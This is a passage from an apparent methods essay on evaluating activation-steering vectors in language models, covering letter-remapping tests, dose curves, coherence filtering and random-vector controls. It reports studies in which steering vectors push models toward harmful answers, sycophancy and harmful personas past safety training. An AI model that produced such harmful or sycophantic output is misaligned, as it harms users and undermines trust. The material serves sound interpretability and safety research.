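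A vector can carry meaning even when the measured meaning effect is negative, because its effect on the letters lowers the score. If a vector affected only the answer letters, raising C and lowering A by the same amount while leaving B unchanged, a gain of 3.00 for C relative to A would put A 1.50 further behind B. The meaning effect in the second row would then be −1.50. The measured value was −0.33, so something else raised the score. By the same rough calculation, a pure letter vector would score about −1.5 in the third row and about 0 in the last three. The measured values are all higher, though only by 0.02 in the last row. These results are consistent with a vector that has a strong effect on the letter and a weaker effect on the meaning.

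More direct evidence of the weaker push came from tests without letters. In one version the model had to answer with the label itself, and in another it had to answer with a made-up codeword defined in the prompt ("dax means taboo; blicket means normal; wug means expected"). The vectors favoured the target answer in both versions, for every model and every contrast. The first result could reflect word association alone, because a vector that Gao and colleagues built from just the label words, without any situation, had almost as large an effect there (2.62, against 2.85 for the original vectors). That vector hardly affected the codeword answers, so the second result is harder to explain by word association. However, the prompt lists the three meanings in their original order, so a preference for the last item in a list could also contribute.

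### Separating the letter from the row

In the remapping test, C is always the third option on the page, whatever it means, so the test can't show whether the vector steers the model towards the letter or the row. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues combined the six assignments of meanings with six row orders and three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), giving 108 conditions for each question. The identifiers are matched by alphabetical or numerical order, so a vector built towards C counts as following the old letter if it steers the model towards Z or 3, whichever row that option is in.

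The identifier mattered more than the row in all four models. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the identifier effect ranged from 0.56 to 2.02, the meaning effect from 0.08 to 0.53 and the row effect from 0.09 to 0.16. In Qwen, by contrast, the meaning effect was the largest at 2.20, followed by 1.55 for the identifier and 1.22 for the row.

New identifiers greatly weakened the effect. In Mistral it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers. Much of the vector's influence therefore depends on the particular letters in the prompts that produced it, which fits the word-promotion explanation if the vector promotes a letter instead of a word. The effect that carries over to Z and 3 needs another explanation, perhaps that the model treats last options or late letters alike. Gao and colleagues caution that the result is not evidence that the model represents an abstract index.

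The models followed the letter more than the meaning even on the 309 pairs of situations that a model judged correctly under all six assignments. On these pairs the identifier effect was 1.46, which was 0.43 larger than the meaning effect. A weak grasp of the meaning could otherwise have explained the pattern, because without steering the models classified only 47 to 51 per cent of situations correctly on average, where guessing would give 33 per cent.

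### Late layers, after the options have appeared

These vectors came from about three quarters of the way through each model, which is later than most people steer. Gao and colleagues repeated the remapping test at four depths with vectors of equal length, this time measuring changes in probability. Halfway through the models, the old-letter effect was 0.065, and the meaning effect was larger by 0.061. At three quarters of the depth, the old-letter effect had risen to 0.215 and exceeded the meaning effect by 0.236. The letter problem therefore occurs mainly in late layers. It may be small around layer 13 of 32, where the 2023 CAA vectors for Llama 2 worked best.

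The next experiment used the same late layer but recorded the activations at the end of the situation, before the question and the options. The old-letter effect fell by 98.3 per cent, from 0.218 to 0.004. Lengthening the new vector to match the old one didn't bring the effect back, and neither did adding it at the point in the prompt where it had been recorded. So the vector contains the letter only if it is recorded after the model has read which letter stands for what.

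The earlier vector lost much of its meaning effect along with the letter effect. The meaning effect fell from 0.017 to 0.007, and the vector's overall influence on the answers fell by more than 90 per cent. Recording activations before the options would therefore avoid the letter but produce a vector that hardly steers these answers. The model may well have information about the norm at that point, but adding the difference of means doesn't use it.

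### The small part of the vector that moves the letters

Gao and colleagues also asked which part of the late vector produces the effect. For each training prompt, they computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' logits with respect to the residual stream. This gives the direction in which a small change to the stream most increases one letter's logit relative to the other's. The gradient includes both the direct path to the unembedding and the effects through later layers, whereas Gupta's projection test removes only the direct path. They stacked the gradients and used singular value decomposition to extract the few directions that account for most of them. Although the models' residual streams have thousands of dimensions, between 4 and 16 directions were enough to capture over 90 per cent of the gradients' squared length on held-out validation prompts.

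They then split the steering vector into its projection onto these directions and a perpendicular remainder:

v = v∥ + v⊥

The projection v∥ accounted for 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared norm (about 39 per cent of its length), but on its own it preserved 96.3 per cent of the old-letter effect. The remainder accounted for the other 84.6 per cent of the squared norm and preserved only 1.0 per cent of the effect. Scaling the remainder up to the full vector's length made almost no difference.

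The method partly guarantees this result. A small push changes the letters' logits only through its component along their gradients, so the remainder v⊥, which is nearly perpendicular to those gradients, can't change any letter's logit much. It can't produce much of a meaning effect either, because in this test the model expresses the meaning by writing a letter. So the failure of v⊥ to steer towards "expected" isn't evidence that it lacks information about social norms.

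Two of the controls are more informative. Random vectors of the same length as v∥, drawn from the same few directions, had an old-letter effect of only 0.009, against 0.207 for v∥, so the steering vector must point in a specific direction within this small space. A vector made by averaging the gradients, without contrasting taboo and expected situations, had nearly twice the old-letter effect of a CAA vector of equal length (0.417 against 0.215). With the original letters, where C is the label for "expected", this effect would presumably have looked like excellent steering towards the concept.

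### Tasks and models in which the meaning wins

Steering sometimes follows the meaning more than the old letter. This happened on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday actions that the model has to classify as bad, ok or good. Averaged over the four models, the meaning effect was positive and larger than the old-letter effect in all five remappings. For example, when A stood for ok, B for bad and C for good, steering shifted the probabilities by 0.156 towards the target meaning and by 0.030 towards the old letter.

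The task may explain the difference, since "good" and "bad" are simpler and more familiar categories than "taboo" and "expected". The training pairs also contrasted different actions, whereas NormBank's pairs describe the same behaviour under different circumstances. But Gao and colleagues also used a slightly higher strength and steered three of the four models at middle layers, and on NormBank, too, the effect followed the meaning more than the answer label halfway through the models. The experiment does not separate the effect of the layer from that of the task. If the layer is the reason, steering at middle layers may be safer than the NormBank results suggest.

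In the third dataset, MNLI, models judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Gao and colleagues used the same late layers as for NormBank. The average again favoured the old letter in all five remappings, as did Gemma, Llama and Mistral, but Qwen favoured the meaning in all five. Better understanding of the questions does not seem to explain Qwen's result. Qwen was among the most accurate models without steering, but Gemma answered about 65 per cent of the questions correctly, far more than Mistral, and had the strongest preference for the old letter.

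Even Qwen's result on NormBank depends on the test. It favoured the meaning across the 108 conditions, but favoured the old letter at late layers in the depth experiment. The depth experiment used only A/B/C as identifiers and measured changes in probability. The 108 conditions also include X/Y/Z and 1/2/3, which have a weaker influence on the result.

Gao and colleagues found the same pattern beyond CAA when they repeated the NormBank test with inference-time intervention, which adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads. Averaged across three models, the effect followed the old letter more than the meaning in all five remappings. They left out Llama because the method failed to steer it even with the original letters.

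### A vector averaged over all six assignments

If the letter gets into the vector because C always meant "expected", one remedy is to average the vectors built under every assignment of letters to meanings. Gao and colleagues averaged the vectors from all six assignments, rescaled the result to the original vector's length and tested it in the 108 conditions.

| Identifier effect minus meaning effect | Original vector | Averaged vector |
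|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma | 0.82 | −0.86 |

Averaging fixed most of the problem. The effect switched to following the meaning in Llama and Gemma, followed it more strongly in Qwen, and still followed the identifier slightly in Mistral. The averaged vector also had a larger effect than the original when the models answered with the label in words (3.91 against 2.85). With the original letters, the effect dropped from 4.62 to 1.26, so most of the original score had depended on C being the letter for "expected". This test is an easy one because it uses the same six assignments that went into the vector.

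Steering can follow the meaning of a label without improving the model's judgement of which situations the label fits. Gao and colleagues tested whether steering helped the models correctly rank pairs of situations, such as the chef and the engineer. Compared with random vectors, both of their vectors lowered the average share of correct rankings in every answer format, by between 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since the researchers add the same vector whatever the situation, so the averaged vector makes "expected" a more likely verdict on the engineer as well as on the chef.

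### When the model writes freely

Researchers often choose multiple-choice tests for convenience. Tan and colleagues wrote that open-ended text is what ultimately matters but is hard to score objectively, and they relied on earlier findings that multiple-choice and open-ended results usually agree. Gao and colleagues checked this agreement with the published CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in Llama 2. Three language models graded 918 free answers for the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 10, and Gao and colleagues used the median grade. On a sample of 180 answers, these grades agreed closely (correlation 0.93) with those of human annotators who did not know which answers came from a steered model.

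| Vector | Model size | Change in multiple choice (log odds) | Change in free answers (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |

The refusal vector looked strong in multiple choice but had no measurable effect on free answers. The sycophancy vector looked ineffective or slightly counterproductive in multiple choice, yet it made the smaller model's free answers clearly more sycophantic. Only the hallucination vector's results agreed across both tests, and the evidence for that comes from the larger model, because the smaller model's +0.29 is within the margin of error. Following the published protocol, the two tests used different steering strengths, so their effect sizes aren't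 comparable, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain why sycophancy went down in one test and up in the other.

In these free answers the models always picked the most likely token, so an unlikely answer, like an unlikely word, can gain a lot in log odds and still not appear in the text. This may account for cases like refusal. A long reply also depends on hundreds of token choices that the score for a single letter doesn't cover.

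Other work suggests the same. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested CAA on seven behaviours in four models. The multiple-choice effects carried over very reliably to new multiple-choice questions (a rank correlation of 0.945) but only unevenly to free text. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that steering a model towards a personality trait made little visible difference when the model described, for instance, a difficult decision. It suggests that the trait may be too subtle to notice in such answers, or that the scenario may override the vector.

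*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces garbled text, which a grader can mistake for the target behaviour, for example by scoring nonsense as hallucination. A positive result in an open-ended test therefore needs a separate check that the text is coherent.

### What a remapping test can and cannot show

If a vector still favours C after C's meaning has changed, the result does not support the claim that the vector controls the concept, at least at that layer and with those answers. The test takes little work and needs no theory of the model's internals. Passing it is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass rules out only the letter as the explanation for the effect (and the position, if the rows are also shuffled). For example, when Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, the published refusal vector's effect on the intended answer stayed within about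 10 per cent of its original size, but the free-form answers still contained no more refusals than before.

A vector can also favour a label's meaning on every question, including those where that label is wrong. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that answered "entailment" to every question, even when the right answer was "contradiction". A late-layer vector seemed to correct this, giving 100 per cent accuracy on the contradictions. But when they applied it to questions where "entailment" was correct, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, and 298 of 500 answers became false contradictions. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the labels' logits gave the same accuracy as the vector. They revealed the bias by keeping the labels and changing which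 one was correct. Remapping the letters might not have revealed it, since a constant preference for "contradiction" could follow the label from A to B.

Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength fixed the contradictions without harming the other questions, but their table lists perfect accuracy on the whole benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, below the 1.5 they chose. Their diagnosis is convincing at 1.5 but uncertain at the weaker strengths.

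Another rival explanation predicts that the effect will follow an answer's content when the letters change. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that vectors for concepts such as correctness mostly track how probable each answer already is. They averaged the scores over different arrangements of the options to reduce the influence of any one letter or position. In a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, a vector built to favour correct answers did so on questions where the model already leaned towards the correct answer, but favoured the wrong answer where the model leaned that way. Such a vector could pass a remapping test, because the answer the model prefers can keep its content under a new letter. Detecting it requires a separate test on the questions that the unsteered model gets wrong.

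A researcher could run the same test on the beginner vector by asking the steered model whether the user is (A) a beginner or (B) an expert, then swapping the letters. If the model now picks B, the vector has moved it towards the option that says "beginner". Adding the idea of a beginner to the model's next words could also cause this, and the test doesn't show whether the model would define a foreign key for this user without being asked.

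## What the dose shows, and where coherence fails

Researchers often repeat a steering experiment at several doses, or values of the coefficient α, because a result at one dose is only a single point on a curve. If answers become steadily simpler as the dose of the beginner vector rises, this doesn't show that the model is becoming surer that the user is a beginner, because word promotion predicts the same trend. A dose curve is more useful for testing the disruption explanation, if the researcher also records how far the text has deteriorated at each dose.

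### How a token's probability grows with the dose

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the curve for a simplified model. A single matrix W turns each context's vector h into logits. No layers follow the steering point, so only the direct path exists. A concept is a set of tokens, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

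Adding αv to h adds αWv to the logits. Because v is a difference of means, Wv is the average of the logits over the positive contexts minus their average over the negative ones. Each logit is the logarithm of a token's probability plus a constant that all tokens in that context share, and such constants cancel when the logits become probabilities. The push on a token z per unit of dose is therefore

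M(z) = average log p(z) over positive contexts − average log p(z) over negative contexts

and its steered probability is

p(z) exp(αM(z)) / (sum of p(z′) exp(αM(z′)) over all tokens z′)

Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM), where α is the dose, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose "simple" starts at 1 per cent with M = 2, and M is zero for all other tokens. Each unit of dose multiplies the odds of "simple" by about 7.4, so its probability rises to 7 per cent at dose 1, 36 per cent at dose 2, 80 per cent at dose 3 and 97 per cent at dose 4. Plotted against dose, the probability follows an S-shaped curve even though nothing in the model has a threshold.

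Promoted words also compete with each other. If "easy" starts at 5 per cent with M = 1, its probability rises to 12 and then 20 per cent over the first two units of dose, then drops to 17 and 8 per cent as "simple" takes over. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly all tokens rise and fall this way, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower doses than tokens inside it. The total probability of the concept's tokens keeps rising. A researcher who counts only "easy" could therefore see the effect fade even as the vector promotes simple vocabulary more strongly.

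The same model gives the cost of steering. For small doses, the model's average loss on ordinary text (how badly it predicts the next token) rises by

½ × (variance of M) × α²

where the variance is an average over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because training has already brought the loss to its minimum. The change in a token's probability, by contrast, is at first proportional to α. Halving a small dose therefore roughly halves the effect but cuts the damage to about a quarter. This makes low doses valuable as evidence: general damage is an unlikely cause of a behaviour that appears while the loss has barely moved.

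Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared these predictions with eleven real models, from 9 million to 8 billion parameters, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. At middle and late layers, the probabilities of single tokens mostly rose and fell as predicted, and the loss followed a U-shaped curve around dose zero. The S-shaped concept curve appeared in most cases, but was less clean for harder concepts such as lying.

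The concept curve also depended on the grader, a language model instructed to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. One curve for "evil" had an early hump because the grader counted words like "cold" and "sad". Stricter instructions removed most of the hump.

In a real transformer, a very large dose turns any vector into a word-promotion vector, even one that works by another route at useful doses. Each layer normalises its input, so the later layers can add only a limited amount to the stream, while αv grows without limit. If the researcher steers every position, the stream comes to point along v as the dose grows, whatever the prompt was, and the logits approach those that the logit lens gives for v alone. At a dose of 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" for a joy vector, and "brilliant" and "impeccable" for a sycophancy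 vector.

### Steering as a shift in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, start from something close to the represented-meaning explanation. They suppose that a model has a degree of belief in a concept, for instance that it should answer as a psychopathic character. Examples of such answers in the prompt supply evidence for the concept, and steering changes the model's prior belief in it. Under Bayes's rule the two contributions add up in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability for the concept divided by the probability against it):

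log-odds of the concept = b + aα + γN^k

Here b is the starting belief, a is the effect of one unit of dose, N is the number of examples, and γ and k describe how evidence accumulates. The exponent k is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

With b = −4, the model starts with a belief of about 2 per cent. If γ and k are both 0.5, 64 examples bring the belief to 50 per cent. A dose that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 16. A moderate dose can therefore make a prompt that previously had little effect suddenly change the model's behaviour.

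Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with five personas, three of them harmful (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism) and two nihilistic. For each persona, they used 1,000 questions asking whether a statement is something the model would say. They varied the dose and put up to 128 examples in the prompt. They then fitted the four constants on some of the doses and predicted the model's behaviour at the others. Predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.98. The predicted and observed numbers of examples at which the persona takes over correlated at 0.97. Fits were similarly close in a Qwen model, a Gemma model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

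These are averages over many prompts and hold only within a limited range, up to a dose of 3 in either direction for the harmful personas and 1.5 for the nihilistic ones. Even so, the fit is remarkably good for an equation with four constants. But word promotion leads to the same equation. In the model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the log-odds of answering "Yes" rather than "No" are

log(p(Yes)/p(No)) + α(M(Yes) − M(No))

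The examples in the prompt affect only the first term, and the dose affects only the second. The S-shaped curve and the additive effect of examples would therefore appear whether steering shifts a belief or a word's score. The close fit is good evidence that steering adds a roughly constant amount to some log-odds, but it doesn't show whether those are the log-odds of a concept or of a token.

The design of the questions is more informative than the fit. "Yes" matches the persona on half of the questions and "No" on the other half. A constant push towards "Yes" would help on the first half and hurt on the second, so it could not produce the steady rise that Bigelow and colleagues observed. The vector's effect must therefore depend on the statement in the question, which rules out the simplest form of word promotion. The vector's persona label could still be too specific, because a vector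 that favours whichever answer safety training discourages would give similar results for the harmful personas.

At doses beyond the working range, the answers fell to chance, even after many examples. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such doses move the activations out of the region where the model represents the concept linearly. The large-dose limit described above would also reduce the answers to chance. In that limit, the output no longer depends on the question, so the model gives "Yes" the same probability p for every question. It then matches the persona with probability p on half the questions and 1 − p on the other half, which averages to 50 per cent.

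### A ceiling for words that follow from a belief

The two accounts make different predictions when a word is only loosely tied to the concept. In the belief account, the probability of any output is an average over the concepts the model considers, weighted by its belief in each. For the beginner vector, this gives

p(word) = p(beginner) × p(word, given a beginner) + p(expert) × p(word, given an expert)

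Strengthening the model's belief that the user is a beginner can make a word only as frequent as it is in answers to people the model already takes to be beginners, while promoting the word directly can raise its frequency past that level.

Suppose the model opens 20 per cent of its answers to beginners with "Simply", and 2 per cent of its answers to experts. Before steering, it assigns a 10 per cent probability to the user being a beginner. Each unit of dose adds 2 to the model's log-odds, either that the user is a beginner or that the answer opens with "Simply".

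| Dose | Answers opening with "Simply" if steering shifts the belief | Answers opening with "Simply" if steering promotes the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 10% | 23% |
| 2 | 17% | 68% |
| 3 | 20% | 94% |

The persona experiments could not reveal such a ceiling, because Bigelow and colleagues treat the probability of the matching answer as equal to the belief, which puts the ceiling at 100 per cent on either account. A researcher could look for a lower ceiling by telling the unsteered model that the user is a beginner, measuring how often it uses the word, and checking whether the steered curve levels off at about that rate. If a vector shifts the belief and also promotes the word directly, the curve might level off briefly and then climb further because of the direct effect.

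A shifted belief should also move several behaviours together. At dose 1 in this example, the belief is 45 per cent, so the steered model's quizzes, book recommendations and opening words should each be 45 per cent of the way from what it gives experts to what it gives beginners. If steering works by promoting words, there is no reason to expect the same fraction each time, since each behaviour involves different tokens. A mismatch would be weaker evidence against a shifted belief than a match would be for one, because the model might represent experience, age and confidence separately and the vector might shift each by a different amount.

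### Harmful answers at five doses

Both tests require doses at which the model still answers the question, and this range can be narrow. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, studied whether a steering vector from one narrow task can have the same effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests, and subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's. They then added the resulting vectors to the original model at its first sixteen layers while it answered 313 harmful requests.

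Language models graded each answer for harm and for coherence. A coherence score above 50 out of 100 counted as a pass.

| Dose | Coherent answers, of 313 | Coherent and harmful answers | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 94.1 |
| 2 | plotted only | 27 | plotted only |
| 2.5 | plotted only | 117 | plotted only |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4.3 |

Coherent harmful answers more than quadrupled between doses 2 and 2.5, then fell by two thirds at dose 3. Cao and colleagues warn against reading this fall as a return to safety. One answer at dose 3 began with the same formatting marker four times in a row, and the answer to the same request at dose 5 was almost empty. Someone who tested only the first and last doses might have concluded that the vector does almost nothing.

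The peak also shows that the harmful answers were not just a by-product of broken text, since at least 117 answers at dose 2.5 were coherent. A milder disruption might still damage the model's ability to refuse before it damages its grammar. Cao and colleagues also tried a vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code, at dose 3 and layers 22 to 25. It produced no harmful answers, and all 313 answers were coherent, so the model did stay safe in this case. Under the same settings, the insecure-code vector produced 73 coherent harmful answers. This suggests that the vector's content matters, although Cao and colleagues did not scale the two vectors to equal length.

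### What the incoherent answers leave out

At dose 3, 40 of the 313 answers (13 per cent) were both coherent and harmful. Those 40 were 63 per cent of the 63 coherent answers. A researcher who discards incoherent text before calculating the rate would report the higher figure, and might conclude that the vector has a stronger effect at dose 3 than at dose 2.5, where the rate among all answers was 37 per cent.

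Neither figure shows what the model would have done on the other 250 requests if its text had been coherent. The harmful rate could be anywhere from 13 per cent, if none of those answers would have been harmful, to 93 per cent, if all of them would have been. At dose 5 the same calculation gives a range from 0 to 99 per cent, so the results at that dose provide almost no information about harmful intent.

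Filtering out incoherent answers is a problem because steering affects which answers remain. Suppose a researcher asks 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and the unsteered model gives simple answers to 40 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. A steering vector has no effect on simplicity but garbles 40 of the hard answers at random. The 60 coherent answers that remain include 40 simple answers to easy questions and about 2 to hard ones, so the share of simple answers rises from 50 to 70 per cent.

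In this example, comparing each coherent steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same question would reveal the error, because the unsteered model also gave simple answers to about 42 of those 60 questions. But this comparison leaves out the questions whose steered answers were incoherent, and those that remain may be the ones on which the vector has the weakest effect. It is safer to keep every question in the denominator, report incoherent answers as a separate outcome and give the possible range.

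The coherence threshold is a choice, and raising it would lower the counts of harmful answers, probably most at doses where many answers are borderline. In the study by Cao and colleagues, a score of 50 means a partly coherent but rambling answer. The grader also considers relevance to the question, and a clear refusal can score highly. The distribution of coherence scores at each dose shows how much the counts depend on the threshold.

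### Fluent text with invented facts

A coherence filter can also let damaged text through. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered thirteen models on summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity and tested eleven doses from −5 to +5. Beyond a dose of 2 in either direction, summary quality dropped substantially in all models, though less in larger ones.

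The decline had two stages. First the models invented facts that suited the vector. For example, a summary steered towards positive sentiment might report good news that was not in the article. At higher doses they repeated words associated with the vector, much as the large-dose limit predicts. A summary from the first stage can read well, and readers can detect the invented facts only by comparing it with the original article. For the beginner vector, the equivalent would be a clear and simple but wrong explanation of a database index.

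The readability vector is an example of how much the dose can matter. On a scale where lower scores mean simpler text, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries of news articles averaged 6.00 without steering, 4.94 at dose 1 and 5.40 at dose 2. Doubling the dose made the summaries less simple on average and doubled the spread of scores.

Toxicity appeared only at doses of about 2 or more, where the text often collapsed into loops of toxic words. Braun and colleagues conclude that the vector captures the direction of toxicity and that safety training resists it. The loops alone don't show that the vector captures this direction, because a vector that only promotes insults would also produce text that classifiers score as highly toxic.

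Combining the toxicity vector with a prompt that encourages toxic language gives better evidence that the vector has an effect at lower doses. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, moderate doses combined with such a prompt greatly increased toxicity without a complete breakdown of the text, which neither method achieved alone. We would expect this if the prompt and the vector both add to the log-odds of an output that starts out very unlikely.

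### Turning the stream and lengthening it

Adding a steering vector v to the residual stream h turns h towards v and usually makes it longer, which is one reason high doses damage the text. If v is perpendicular to h, adding it always does both.

| Length of αv relative to h | Angle through which the stream turns | New length relative to h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 |
| 2 | 63° | 2.24 |
| 3 | 72° | 3.16 |

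Each added unit of dose changes the stream's direction less than the one before, but the stream keeps getting longer. The later layers' outputs stay at roughly their usual size, so they have less effect on the longer stream. If the later layers would normally add a vector half as long as h, their contribution is 50 per cent of the stream's length without steering but only 16 per cent in the last row of the table. High doses therefore weaken the later computation that the represented-meaning explanation depends on and give the direct path more influence.

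Some methods avoid this by rotating h towards v while keeping its length constant. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* examines changes in direction and length separately in seven language models. It finds that the models represent concepts mainly in direction, which supports the rotating methods, but that length still affects the stability of steering and its downstream effects. Two methods can therefore move a concept equally far and still produce different behaviour.

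The distinction also allows a control for the beginner vector. A researcher could lengthen the stream by as much as steering does without changing its direction. If the answers still become simpler, the content of the vector cannot be the cause. Rotating the stream without lengthening it would show how much of the effect comes from direction.

A coefficient therefore has no fixed meaning across experiments. In one comparison of settings, Cao and colleagues counted 40 coherent harmful answers when they steered layers 0 to 15 at dose 3, and 105 when they steered layers 22 to 25 at the same dose. The length of αv relative to h is a better unit for comparing experiments, and the size of the changes that ordinary prompts cause at the steered layer may be better still.

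### Both signs, and a dose fixed in advance

Negative doses help separate the effect of a vector's content from general damage. If steering works through content, reversing the sign should reverse the effect, whereas damage should look much the same in both directions. In the small Llama model, average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 was −0.55 at dose −2, −0.08 without steering and 0.79 at dose 2. The part of the effect that depends on the sign is half the difference between the two steered scores, or 0.67. The part common to both signs is 0.20, the amount by which the midpoint of the steered scores, 0.12, exceeds the unsteered score.

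The second part is only a rough measure of damage. A score near the top or bottom of its scale can't move equally far both ways. Braun and colleagues, for example, could not reduce toxicity with negative doses because the unsteered summaries contained almost none. Positive and negative doses can also change the length of the stream differently. If αv is as long as h and at an angle of 60 degrees to it, adding αv makes the stream 73 per cent longer, but subtracting αv leaves the length unchanged.

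Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, trained a vector that makes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more relationship-seeking, meaning warmer, more personal and more inclined to claim feelings. They set the range of doses before their main experiments, in a calibration study with 297 people and five doses from −1 to +1. Relationship-seeking behaviour rose linearly with the dose, and coherence showed no significant linear trend. In the two randomised trials that followed, one of which lasted four weeks, 3,534 other participants talked to the steered models.

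In the four-week trial, people found moderately relationship-seeking models the most engaging and became most attached to them. Both effects were weaker at the highest dose. This decline more likely reflects how people react to too much warmth than deteriorating text or a vector that had stopped working, because the calibration study found that relationship-seeking behaviour kept increasing with dose.

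The coherence check tests for a linear trend, so it would miss equal losses at −1 and +1, yet the theory of steering strength predicts a loss on both sides of zero. A test for curvature, or a comparison of each dose with zero, would be more likely to detect such a loss.

Choosing the dose on separate data also keeps a researcher from overstating a vector's effect. Suppose the vector's true success rate is 30 per cent at each of five doses, and she tests each dose on 100 different questions. The best of the five results will average about 35 per cent through luck alone. If she reports that result as the vector's success rate, she will be about five points too high on average, and the error grows with the number of layers and doses she tries.

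For the beginner vector, she could use one set of questions to find the doses that leave answers as coherent and accurate as they are without steering. She would then fix a dose within that range and measure its effect on new questions. She would also publish the results for every dose, positive and negative, with the number of incoherent answers at each, so that readers can see whether the effect appears before the answers become incoherent.

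## Comparison vectors and off-target effects

Suppose the beginner vector makes answers simpler at a dose that leaves them fluent and accurate. Many other vectors might have had the same effect. To find out, the researcher adds comparison vectors at the same layer, token positions and dose, and scores the answers by the same rules. What she can conclude depends on how closely each comparison vector resembles v.

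### Five kinds of comparison vector

The simplest control is a random vector with the same norm as the steering vector v. To make one, a researcher draws each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescales the result to the length of v. If this vector simplifies the answers as much as v does, the effect comes from the size of the push and v's label is irrelevant. However, v can outperform this control fairly easily, because a model's activations vary mostly along a small number of directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, recorded a Llama model's activations on 200 prompts and found variance above a small threshold in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. On average, 1.5 per cent of a random vector's squared length lies in those 60 dimensions, so later layers may respond to it less than to a vector built from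 real activations.

A covariance-matched random vector removes this weakness. The researcher draws it at random so that it tends to point along the directions in which activations vary most, then rescales it to the length of v. An easy way to get one is to take the difference between the activations for two ordinary texts chosen at random. If v simplifies the answers more than many such vectors do, she can rule out the possibility that any push along the model's usual directions of variation would have the same effect.

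For a shuffled-label vector, she keeps the training prompts and the recipe but decides by coin toss which message in each pair counts as the beginner's. This tests whether the variation among these particular prompts is enough to produce the effect. It doesn't control for confounds. If the beginners' messages are shorter, shuffling breaks the labels' link to length as well as to expertise, so v could beat every shuffled vector because of length alone. The shuffled differences also mostly cancel, so she has to scale the result up a lot to match v's length. If she swapped fewer than half of the pairs, this magnifies a remnant of v, which she can avoid by swapping exactly half.

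A vector for another concept comes from a real contrast, so it has a meaning of its own. If a vector for "the user is in a hurry" simplifies the answers just as much, the effect is not specific to expertise. A vector for "the user is a child" makes a much stricter test than one for "the user likes cooking", because it would also be expected to simplify the answers. The secure-code vector that produced no harmful answers in the study of emergent misalignment was this kind of comparison.

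Adding the reversed vector, −v, is the same as steering with v at a negative strength. This comparison helps to rule out general damage as the cause of an effect, but not word promotion, because −v directly lowers the same logits that v directly raises.

### How many random vectors are enough

Assume for the sake of argument that v is nothing special, and that its effect on simplicity is just another draw from the distribution that produces the effects of random vectors. If the researcher tests v and k random vectors, each of the k + 1 has the same chance of having the largest effect. The chance that v comes first is therefore 1/(k + 1), which is the smallest p-value that the comparison can give. More generally,

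p = (1 + m)/(1 + k)

where m is the number of random vectors whose effect is at least as large as that of v. With 19 random vectors and no match, p is 1/20, or 0.05. If one of the 19 matches v, p rises to 0.10. With five random vectors it can't fall below 0.17, and with one it can't fall below 0.5.

More test questions don't make up for too few random vectors, because even ten thousand questions about one vector don't show how much random vectors differ from each other. A very large gap can be convincing with fewer than 19 random vectors, but the argument then depends on an assumption about how rare extreme ones are. If the researcher chose the best of ten doses for v, she also has to choose the best of ten for each random vector. If she tests 50 behaviours and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm, the usual correction requires p = 0.001 for each behaviour, which takes 999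 random vectors.

### Why a random vector says little about words

A low p-value from a comparison with random vectors is evidence against disruption, but not against word promotion. Suppose v has a cosine of 0.1 with the unembedding row for "simple" and directly raises the word's logit by 2. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of the same length typically has a cosine of about ±0.016 with that row, so it is equally likely to raise or lower the logit by about 0.3. Word promotion alone would therefore give v a larger effect than nearly all random vectors. Testing more random vectors would lower the p-value without ruling out word promotion.

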